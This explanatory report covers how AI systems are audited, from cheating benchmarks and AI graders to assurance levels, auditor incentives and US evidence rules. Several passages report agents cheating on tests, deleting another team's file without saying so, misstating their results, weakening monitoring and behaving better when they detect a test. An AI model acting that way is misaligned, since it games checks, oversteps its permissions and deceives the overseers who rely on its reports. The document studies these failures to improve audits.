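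*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows why tools and prompts belong in the report. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by, for example, finding published solutions online or reading the answer from the test's files. The strictest prompt forbidding this cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after such warnings, but some of those increases could be chance. The study's 1,518 runs work out to one per model, task and prompt, so each model's rate under a given prompt depends on only 23 runs.

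Bean and colleagues provide a checklist for benchmark designers, who should define what they are measuring, say what they left out, score distinct abilities separately, and explain any data they reused from older tests. The checklist doesn't cover how an auditor ran the benchmark on a particular day, so an audit report needs both sets of details. The auditor should also keep every output so that someone else can check the grading even if the developer withdraws the model within months.

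### Gray Swan's cheating rates

An error rate is much easier to interpret when the tester specifies which cases to test and what counts as an error. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios and keep them private to prevent contamination.

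*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, in which Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

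Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank near the top of the table is uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference between the top and the bottom.

Each figure is the average of the rates in the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would have serious trouble with the first model and little with the second. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, which a buyer should check before relying on the average.

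The rates are therefore a reasonable basis for predicting how these models would compare in further runs of the same scenarios, but a weaker guide to anything else. Gray Swan's rates for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were level. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) describes a different set of tasks with opportunities to cheat, in which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

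How often an agent cheats also depends on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that plans to use agents in teams therefore needs them tested in teams.

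Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

The tuberculosis software gives an X-ray the same score whether it comes from an auditor or a clinic. A language model may behave differently if something in a task suggests that it is a test. If it does, the error rate measured in the audit does not apply to ordinary use.

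peralice tried adding one sentence to the start of a task that Fable 5.2 often cheated on, telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

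The effect on an audit could still be large. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs when it classifies the situation as a test and in 34% otherwise. If it correctly classifies 90% of the auditor's tasks as tests, the auditor will measure a cheating rate of 9.7%. If it misclassifies 10% of real work as tests, it will cheat in 31.3% of real runs. Running more tests will only give the auditor a more precise estimate of the 9.7%.

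An auditor can check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test by running the same tasks with and without a statement that they are a test. A large difference is a good reason not to trust the measured error rate. A small difference is less informative, since the model may have detected the test either way. Building tests from real customer requests, with the same tools and files, also helps because the tasks then contain fewer signs of an audit.

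Better still, the auditor can examine how the model behaved outside tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) analysed about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies AI behaviour. In a public collection of sessions, agents seriously misrepresented their success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review of their work in 1.9%. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert. In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%.

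So even "coding agents in real use" is too broad a category to have one error rate. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. An auditor of a particular company needs that company's own logs.

Complaints can't replace those logs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, 121 of which its AI classifier rated severe. Nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They could still help an auditor find kinds of error that a test left out.

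### When an AI does the grading

Reading 8,600 sessions would take people a very long time, so Zhang used a language model to judge them. Graders like this are increasingly useful to auditors, but they make mistakes. When real cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as in screening for a rare disease.

Suppose an AI grader reads 10,000 runs, of which 100 involve cheating. It misses 20% of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 80 cheating runs and 198 honest ones, so the reported cheating rate will be 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%.

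If the auditor knows the grader's false positive rate *f* and false negative rate *m*, the true rate is (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *m*). Here that gives 0.78% ÷ 0.78, or 1%. But the auditor has to estimate *f* from a sample of runs that people have also graded, and a small error in that estimate changes the result a lot. The corrected rate would be 1.6% if the auditor estimated *f* at 1.5%, and under 0.4% if the estimate were 2.5%.

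People can instead check every run that the grader flags. NIST did this when it searched old agent tests for successful cheating, and acknowledged that it might still have missed some. In the example, checking would leave the 80 real cases and give a rate of 0.8%, which is too low. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its grader on cases of cheating that people had already found, to estimate how many it missed, and treats its results as lower bounds. Cases that people found may be easier to spot, so the grader's real miss rate could be higher than in that test.

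Zhang particularly wanted to avoid false positives among severe cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable expanded a short description and annotated examples of each behaviour into detailed grading instructions. Staff then reviewed and rewrote these by hand. The judge had to record whether the behaviour was present, whether it was severe, and whether the decision was close. An auditor could send the close decisions to a person.

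Human reviewers can also wrongly overrule an AI grader. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs for cheating, peralice skimmed them and concluded from the model's account of its work that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. Reviewers should therefore check an agent's actions as well as its account of them.

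A model may be good at producing whatever AI graders like, as Mowshowitz suspects of GPT-6.2 Astra. An AI grader could then give high marks to answers that disappoint the person who asked, and comparing the grader's marks with human marks on another model's answers wouldn't reveal this. The auditor should therefore measure the grader's errors separately for each model.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes coding tasks with built-in opportunities to cheat, where software can automatically detect whether an agent takes them. This is more reliable than having an AI or a person judge whether the agent cheated, but it can't measure how often agents cheat in ways the designers didn't plan for.

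### Fix the use, or audit the developer

One way to give a general-purpose model an error rate is to measure it for a specific use. The clinics could define an error as an answer that two pharmacists independently judge unsafe, and require a rate below 1% for messages from their own patients. The auditor would then test a stated version of the model, with the clinics' instructions and tools, on a random sample of those messages. If the pharmacists found no unsafe answers among 300, the clinics could be 95% confident that the chatbot met the limit on messages like these.

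Auditing a general-purpose model for one use involves the same methods as an audit of the tuberculosis software and has the same weaknesses. The result may not hold after an update, and a hospital that uses the model to summarise medical records learns almost nothing from an audit of a different use. The developer can't pay for a separate audit of every possible use, and often doesn't know what the uses are. The organisation that deploys the model is usually better placed to define and collect the cases.

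The alternative is to audit how the developer manages risk. The auditor would examine whether the company looks for serious dangers before releasing a model, whether its tests could detect them, who can stop a release, and what happens after an incident. Illinois's yearly audits of frontier developers examine the company in this way, so no customer has to choose a use first. This approach also suits dangers for which an average is of little use. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, a 99% refusal rate for such requests would not be very reassuring, because an attacker can keep asking.

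A risk-management audit can't replace a measurement of accuracy, for the same reason that a certificate for good procedures can't. A developer might test carefully for cyberattacks and never check what its model tells patients about combining medicines. Clinics that have only such an audit should treat their chatbot's error rate as unknown.

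## How sure must the auditor be, and what access does that take?

Two auditors could both report that the tuberculosis software meets its 10% limit after doing very different amounts of work. One might spend a week reading the company's test results and questioning its staff, while the other spends three months running new tests and comparing the results with the company's records. A clinic that sees only the conclusion can't tell which audit it is relying on. Accountants had this problem long before AI auditors did, and they partly solved it by giving strong and weak conclusions different names and wording.

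### Reasonable and limited assurance

When accountants audit something other than past financial results, such as a sustainability report or compliance with a law, many follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard's two levels of assurance depend on "engagement risk", the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion about information that contains a serious mistake. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows a higher risk, but the audit must still increase readers' confidence by a worthwhile amount.

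The IAASB doesn't put a percentage on either level of assurance, so reasonable assurance isn't the same as a 95% confidence interval. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were selected, while engagement risk also includes the possibility that the company hid a bad test or that the answer key was wrong.

An auditor giving reasonable assurance states an opinion, for example that the software misses no more than 10% of people with tuberculosis, whereas one giving limited assurance writes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that it misses more. An auditor who had hardly looked could truthfully write that, so the IAASB requires limited-assurance reports to summarise the work done and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance audit would have given.

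The two levels also require different evidence about process. Suppose the auditor is checking the company's stated miss rate of 6%. For limited assurance, the auditor has to consider how the company arrived at the figure, and asking staff may be enough. For reasonable assurance, the auditor also has to examine the company's controls, such as a rule that nobody may drop an X-ray from the test after seeing the result. Asking staff whether they follow the rule is not enough. If the auditor's conclusion depends on the rule, the auditor must also test whether it worked.

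So accountants require some process evidence for the higher level of assurance. But that evidence is about controls over the reported figure, not over the design of the software. An auditor who measures the miss rate from scratch, instead of using the company's figure, needs it much less.

A single audit can give different levels of assurance on different points. The clinics might pay for reasonable assurance on the miss rate and limited assurance on how the company handles complaints.

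The amount of work can also grow during an audit. The IAASB gives the example of a test that finds a 9% error rate where the limit is 10%. This passes, but the auditor may need to do more because the true rate could easily be over the limit. In a test of 200 patients, 18 misses give a 95% interval of about 5% to 14%. If the measured rate stayed at 9%, the auditor would need more than 3,000 patients to bring the top of the interval below 10%.

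### Material mistakes and types of opinion

Auditors object only to mistakes that are "material", meaning they could reasonably affect the decisions of the people who will use the report. If the company states a miss rate of 6.0% and the auditor finds 6.3%, few clinics would care, but at 11% the software has failed the criterion. Omissions can also be material. A brochure that gives the overall miss rate could be materially wrong if it leaves out that the software misses more than a fifth of patients with HIV.

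Materiality depends on what readers need to know, so it is the same for both levels of assurance. The auditor considers the needs readers share and normally ignores those of one unusual reader, unless the audit is specifically for that reader. A clinic where half the tuberculosis patients have HIV should therefore ask for a separate limit for patients with HIV before the audit starts.

If the auditor has enough evidence and finds no material mistake, the conclusion is "unmodified", which is the favourable result that companies want. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on what went wrong and how much of the result it affects:

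| | Affects part of the result | Affects the result as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The company's figure is wrong | Qualified: the figure is sound except for patients with HIV | Adverse: the figure is wrong |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified: the figure is sound except for one hospital, whose records the auditor couldn't check | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no conclusion |

A disclaimer means that the auditor couldn't determine whether the software is accurate. For example, the company might refuse to reveal which patients were in its training data. The auditor would first look for another way to get the evidence, perhaps by testing the software on patients from a country where the company had never collected X-rays. If that worked, the refusal wouldn't affect the conclusion. If nothing worked, the auditor would have to qualify the conclusion, disclaim it or withdraw.

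An auditor who can see in advance that the client's restrictions will lead to a disclaimer must turn down the job, unless the law requires the audit. The IAASB also forbids auditors to report with only a symbol. A company can put a seal on its website, but the auditor must make a written report readily available with it.

### Four levels for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. These audits would cover safety and security across the whole company. Higher levels require more time and access, and leave fewer ways for the auditor's conclusion to be wrong.

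| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can claim | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system; a few private documents and interviews | Standard tests found no glaring problem | Dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out; staff not following written rules; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; partial access to the models' inner workings; samples of logs and training data; interviews in several departments | The company's own tests are repeatable, and it followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
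| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions; continuous monitoring | The company has no large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams; tamper-evident records; surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

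In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all these developers. They wanted the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but hoped for both by 2027 if investment began quickly. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

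At the two lower levels, auditors can find honest mistakes but probably not fraud. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company states on trust, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit. An AAL-1 audit also covers only one system. A developer may have other versions for particular customers, or research models that only its staff can use, and these may be riskier than the product the auditor tested.

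The levels describe what auditors see and do. How much confidence each deserves is a matter of judgment, because nobody has compared many AAL-1 and AAL-2 conclusions with what later turned out to be true. A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate of accuracy, since these audits are about safety and security. For estimating accuracy, the most useful part of AAL-2 is probably the check that the tested model is the one customers receive. Auditors would record a statistical "signature" of the tested model's behaviour and look for the same signature in the product.

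### What each kind of access adds

With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail against relying on it alone. At the time, outside audits of the leading models consisted mainly of such queries.

The basic objection to black-box access is that an AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. The auditor has to guess which ones matter, and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box access also hides how the parts of a system contribute to the result. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer.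 Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the calculations it performs on each input. An auditor with the tuberculosis software's weights could work out how changing each pixel of an X-ray would affect the software's score, and use this to search directly for a tiny change that makes it miss an obvious case. Without the weights, the auditor would have to find such a change by trial and error or borrow one that works on a similar model. An auditor with the weights could also train the model a little further, which can bring back harmful abilities the developer thought it had removed.

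Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and look for differences. With white-box access, they can check whether the model's internal calculations contain any trace of the user's politics. If there is no trace, the model can't be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, which is stronger evidence than any number of sample conversations. But methods for reading these calculations are imperfect, so the auditor could miss a trace that is there.

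"Outside-the-box" access covers documents, source code, training data, internal test results, and details of how customers use the system. It can show an auditor where to look for problems. If the developers hired people from only one country to rate a chatbot's answers, for example, the auditor knows to test it on questions from other countries. White-box access can't replace outside-the-box access, because the auditor of the tuberculosis software could have every weight and still not know that 300 of the 1,000 test X-rays came from patients in the training data.

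*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) rates black-box access more highly, and calls it the minimum an auditor should have. Such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. AI is also well suited to it, because an auditor can easily query a system repeatedly. The article describes the results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a language model that can recognise a test, and it holds for other software only if customers use the version and settings the auditor tested.

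The two positions are mostly compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. To estimate how often the tuberculosis software misses ordinary cases, an auditor may need only queries and a few documents, and the weights would add little. An attack found with the weights shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. If the claim is that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, a single failure could be a disaster, so the extra ability to search for one with the weights is worth much more.

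Brundage and colleagues add that auditors of such claims should be able to test versions without safety guardrails, to see what could happen if the guardrails failed. They also want auditors to interview staff and read records of decisions. Knowing who wrote a document and what the writer stood to gain helps an auditor judge how far to trust it.

### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a competitor could learn from the training methods. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two developers of advanced AI have had research secrets stolen. Privacy law can also prevent a company from sharing training data, and export controls may stop it from showing certain information to foreign auditors. If several developers use the same auditor, one company's secrets could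 reach another through the auditor.

Google made a different argument in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It held that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for average accuracy, since a neural network's source code reveals little about how often it is wrong. But code can reveal other things that a test may not, such as a mistake in how the developer divided its data, and it is only one of the things an auditor might ask for. (Courts have their own disputes over access to source code.)

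There are several ways to give an auditor more access without handing over a copy of the model:

- **Remote analysis.** The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's computers, which run it and return only the results. Auditors could first practise on a mock version of the model and data. The difficulty is that some results, if the auditor collects enough of them, can be used to reconstruct the weights.
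- **On-site review.** The auditor works in a secure room at the company or on a computer that the company monitors. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, so companies in other sensitive industries already accept outsiders on site.
- **Confidentiality terms.** The auditor signs an agreement about what they may see, store and publish, with penalties for leaks. In company mergers, "clean teams" read a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest.

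Casper and colleagues think these measures can reduce the risk to about the level a developer already accepts from its own staff. Employees may even pose a greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors.

A secure environment can protect both the auditor and the company by hiding the test questions from the company and the model's weights from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested this using software called PySyft and protected areas on Nvidia chips. By January 2026, trials had covered only small models that weren't in commercial use.

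These measures weaken the case for refusing access, but a developer can still refuse unless a law sets the terms, as Illinois's does. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference if the company has no adequate reason for refusing. This could be unfair to a company that is merely overcautious, so they also want an independent body to settle disputes. Under the accountants' standard, a refusal leads to a qualified conclusion, a disclaimer or withdrawal. From any of these, a clinic can tell that the auditor couldn't check something important.

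### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still write a false report if the company being audited can reward them for it. The best evidence on how much this matters is a field experiment on factory pollution that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

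Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which they chose and paid themselves. The rules required audit teams to have suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements.

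The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
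4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers secretly recheck some factories under the old system. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of readings as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

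Under the new system, false reports of this kind were about 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors joining. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut theirs.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

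An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor creates the same basic conflict of interest. The experiment is good evidence that rules about qualifications and rotation may not be enough to overcome it, and that changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor can help a lot. It supports proposals like Anthropic's for a pooled fund, though in Gujarat the fund was combined with random assignment and rechecks. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-2 they would rely on weaker measures, such as disclosing the terms of the audit and making auditors wait before taking jobs in the industry.

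The size of the improvement is much less likely to carry over. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar factories, so random assignment was practical. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and few auditors are qualified to examine them. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of them in the year before the study. An AI developer may face no penalty for an unfavorable audit.

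Rechecking could be easier for some AI systems than for factories, whose emissions vary from day to day. A second auditor who runs the tuberculosis software on the same X-rays, with the same version and settings, should get identical outputs, so a false report would be easy to catch. To catch an auditor who had chosen unusually easy X-rays, the second auditor would need to test new patients. But if the true miss rate is 8% and each auditor tests 200 patients, honest results will often differ by several percentage points, and by more than 5 points about one time in 20. So it would be fairer to judge an auditor on many rechecks than on one, as the Gujarat scheme did when it averaged an auditor's readings.

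### Who counts as an auditor

There is little agreement on who should do AI audits or what they should examine. For their August 2026 review, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about audits of how the parts of an AI system interact with each other and with their surroundings. These contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, from technical performance to trust. One work listed 18 qualities.

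Only 26 of the 58 works reviewed used the word "auditor", and more than half specified no auditor role. Developers took part in almost half of the audits, and nearly three-quarters of the works used an internal approach, partly because outsiders couldn't get the data or model details they needed. Fewer than 5% of the works referred to an established standard or certification. The review covers only one type of audit, relies mainly on academic databases and includes nothing published after November 2024, so it may not reflect what commercial auditors do now.

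Accreditation is one way to make auditors more consistent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certifier, and the certifier audits the company. The standard adds to the general rules for certifiers, which already forbid them to sell advice on management systems. It requires the certifier's staff to understand AI as well as management systems, and it covers how much time an audit should take. This should make it harder for a firm with no knowledge of AI to sell cheap certificates after a quick look at the paperwork. (California's auditor registry is a separate scheme.)

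But accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 shows only that a certifier can audit a management system, not that it can measure a miss rate. A clinic that needs a miss rate measured would do better to look for a testing laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 and check that the accreditation covers the kind of test it needs. Even with an accredited certifier, the company being audited normally chooses and pays the certifier, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The auditors who filed false readings there also had official certificates.

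## What must be shown before a court admits evidence produced by AI?

A clinic can decide for itself whether to trust an auditor's certificate, but a judge has to apply rules of evidence, which lawmakers and courts wrote mainly with human witnesses in mind. Under the United States rules, a program's output can be easier to admit than an auditor's opinion of the program.

Suppose a doctor looks at a patient's X-ray in March, sees nothing wrong and sends her home. In July another hospital finds that she has tuberculosis, and she sues the doctor. Her lawyer runs the March X-ray through the tuberculosis software, which flags it, and wants to show the jury this result as evidence that the disease was already visible. The lawyer also has an auditor's report on how often the software is wrong. According to the law firm Proskauer, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts rule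 changes, has used a similar example in which an AI report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis.

### The software's flag

The lawyer could call a radiologist who used the software to reach an opinion. The radiologist would be an expert witness, and the judge would examine whether relying on the software was sound. The lawyer might instead call a technician who uploaded the X-ray and knows nothing about how the software works. Or the lawyer might call nobody and submit a certificate that the printout is authentic.

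Authenticity is easy to establish, because the lawyer needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the printout is what the lawyer claims it is. A printout can be authentic and still be wrong. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, warns that the federal rule on the reliability of experts, Rule 702, doesn't clearly apply if no expert testifies. (Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee.)

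The rule against hearsay is unlikely to help the doctor either. Hearsay is a statement that someone makes outside the trial and a party offers as proof that what it says is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. The rule probably doesn't apply to software, because software is not a person and, as Furman points out, cross-examination is no remedy for an AI process. If the software flagged the March X-ray as showing tuberculosis, the flag probably wouldn't be hearsay, even though a letter from an absent radiologist saying the same thing would be.

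### The auditor's report

An auditor who testifies in court is an expert witness. The doctor's lawyer can ask how the auditor chose the test patients, who wrote the answer key and who paid for the audit, and the judge can exclude the testimony if the auditor's methods were unreliable.

If the auditor doesn't testify, the report is hearsay, because it is a person's written statement and the patient's lawyer wants to use it to prove that what it says is true, for example that the software misses only 6% of cases. The lawyer would then need an exception to the hearsay rule. One exception covers records that a business makes routinely, but courts are wary of applying it to a report commissioned for a lawsuit. The patient might have an easier time in a suit against the software company. If the company had advertised the audit's findings as true, she could offer them against it as its own statement.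 She could also use a critical audit to prove only that the company had received a warning, which isn't hearsay because it doesn't depend on whether the warning was correct.

Another exception lets a court in a civil case admit a public office's factual findings from an investigation that the law authorised. In a 1988 case about a Navy report that attributed a plane crash to pilot error, the Supreme Court decided that these findings can include opinions. The opponent can still keep a report out by showing that it is untrustworthy, perhaps because the investigators lacked the right skills or had a reason to favour one side. NIST's results on face recognition might qualify. A private auditor's report probably would not, even if a law required the company to commission it and send it to a regulator, because the regulator would not have made the findings.

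The rules are stricter in criminal cases. Prosecutors can't use the exception for official reports to offer an agency's investigative findings against a defendant, who also has a constitutional right to confront witnesses. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), one analyst had carried out a drug test and another presented it in court. The Supreme Court held that the second analyst could not pass on the first's statements to explain the basis for an opinion if those statements were "testimonial", which roughly means made for use as evidence. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without revealing its contents, though Furman reports that most seem to forbid it. An audit that police ordered for a prosecution could raise this problem, but one that a hospital ordered years earlier, to decide whether to buy the software, probably would not.

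In civil cases, an expert may rely on hearsay if other experts in the field would reasonably do so, but the rules strictly limit how much of it the jury hears. A radiologist could therefore use the audit when forming an opinion about the flag.

An audit report can also help get the flag admitted even if the jury never sees the report. Under Rule 104(a), a judge deciding whether to admit evidence isn't bound by the rules of evidence, except those on privilege. The judge can therefore conclude from the report, even though it is hearsay, that the software is reliable, and let the jury see the flag.

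### From general acceptance to error rates

American courts first tested scientific evidence by asking whether other scientists accepted the method behind it. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder tried to introduce the result of an early lie detector, which measured blood pressure. The appeals court refused to allow it because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. Several states, including New York and Illinois, still use a version of this test.

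*Frye* has no separate requirement about inputs or errors. A judge considers them only indirectly, since specialists may reject a method that lacks good data or makes too many mistakes. The test spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but its result depends on which specialists they ask. Radiologists and computer scientists might disagree about the tuberculosis software. Wide use can also come before good evidence. Hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's sepsis program when outside researchers reported that it missed two-thirds of cases.

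In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a drug for morning sickness for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye* in federal courts and that judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. It suggested that they consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has;
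- whether other scientists have reviewed it and it has been published;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether the field generally accepts it.

Of the five factors, testing and the error rate concern results, and the standards concern process. The standards for the tuberculosis software might include a rule about who can change the threshold. None of the factors is specifically about inputs, but a judge can hardly assess a test without asking which cases went into it. In later decisions, the Court extended this duty to technical experts who aren't scientists, made clear that the factors are a flexible guide, and allowed judges to reject an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great.

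The Court set no maximum error rate, and a single maximum would make little sense. In the clinics' test, the software flagged 94% of people with tuberculosis and 8% of people without it. If 2% of the people screened have the disease, only 19% of flags are right. The patient in the lawsuit was more likely to have had it in March than most people screened, because doctors found tuberculosis four months later. If half of such patients already had visible disease in March, 92% of flags would be right. A judge who knows only the error rates therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be right, because that also depends on how common the disease is among similar patients.

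### What Rule 702 requires

Congress and the courts have since built much of this into Rule 702, which governs expert testimony in federal courts. It applies to anyone qualified as an expert by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and it has four further requirements. If a radiologist presented the flag, they might raise these questions:

| Requirement | Questions for the radiologist |
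|---|---|
| (a) The expert's knowledge will help the jury | Can the flag help the jury decide whether a careful doctor would have seen the disease? |
| (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | Was the X-ray clear enough? Did the audit include enough patients like this one? |
| (c) The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods | How often does the software miss tuberculosis or flag healthy people, and who measured this? |
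| (d) The opinion reliably applies those methods to the case | Did the radiologist use the tested version and threshold, and interpret the score correctly? |

Requirement (b) is about inputs, while (c) and (d) are mostly about process. Rule 702 doesn't mention error rates, but judges still use the *Daubert* factors, which include error rates, to decide whether a method is reliable. PCAST made a similar distinction between (c) and (d) in its review of forensic science.

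An amendment in 2023 added that the party offering the expert must show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets these requirements. The Supreme Court had already applied this standard to decisions about admissibility in 1987, but Furman explains that many courts were treating the requirements as questions of how much weight the testimony deserved. A judge who thought an auditor's sample was probably too small might have admitted the testimony anyway and left the jury to discount it. Under the amended rule, the judge should exclude it.

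The burden is to show that the testimony is reliable, not that its conclusion is true. A judge who finds that the software is probably reliable can admit the testimony while doubting that a particular patient had tuberculosis in March, and the jury would then decide whether the patient had it.

### The proposed rule for AI

It is unclear whether any of this applies if the patient's lawyer calls the technician instead of the radiologist. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 in response. The first version, reproduced in the National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and later held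 two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

The committee revised the draft in May 2026 to cover "artificial intelligence". The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice before using the evidence.

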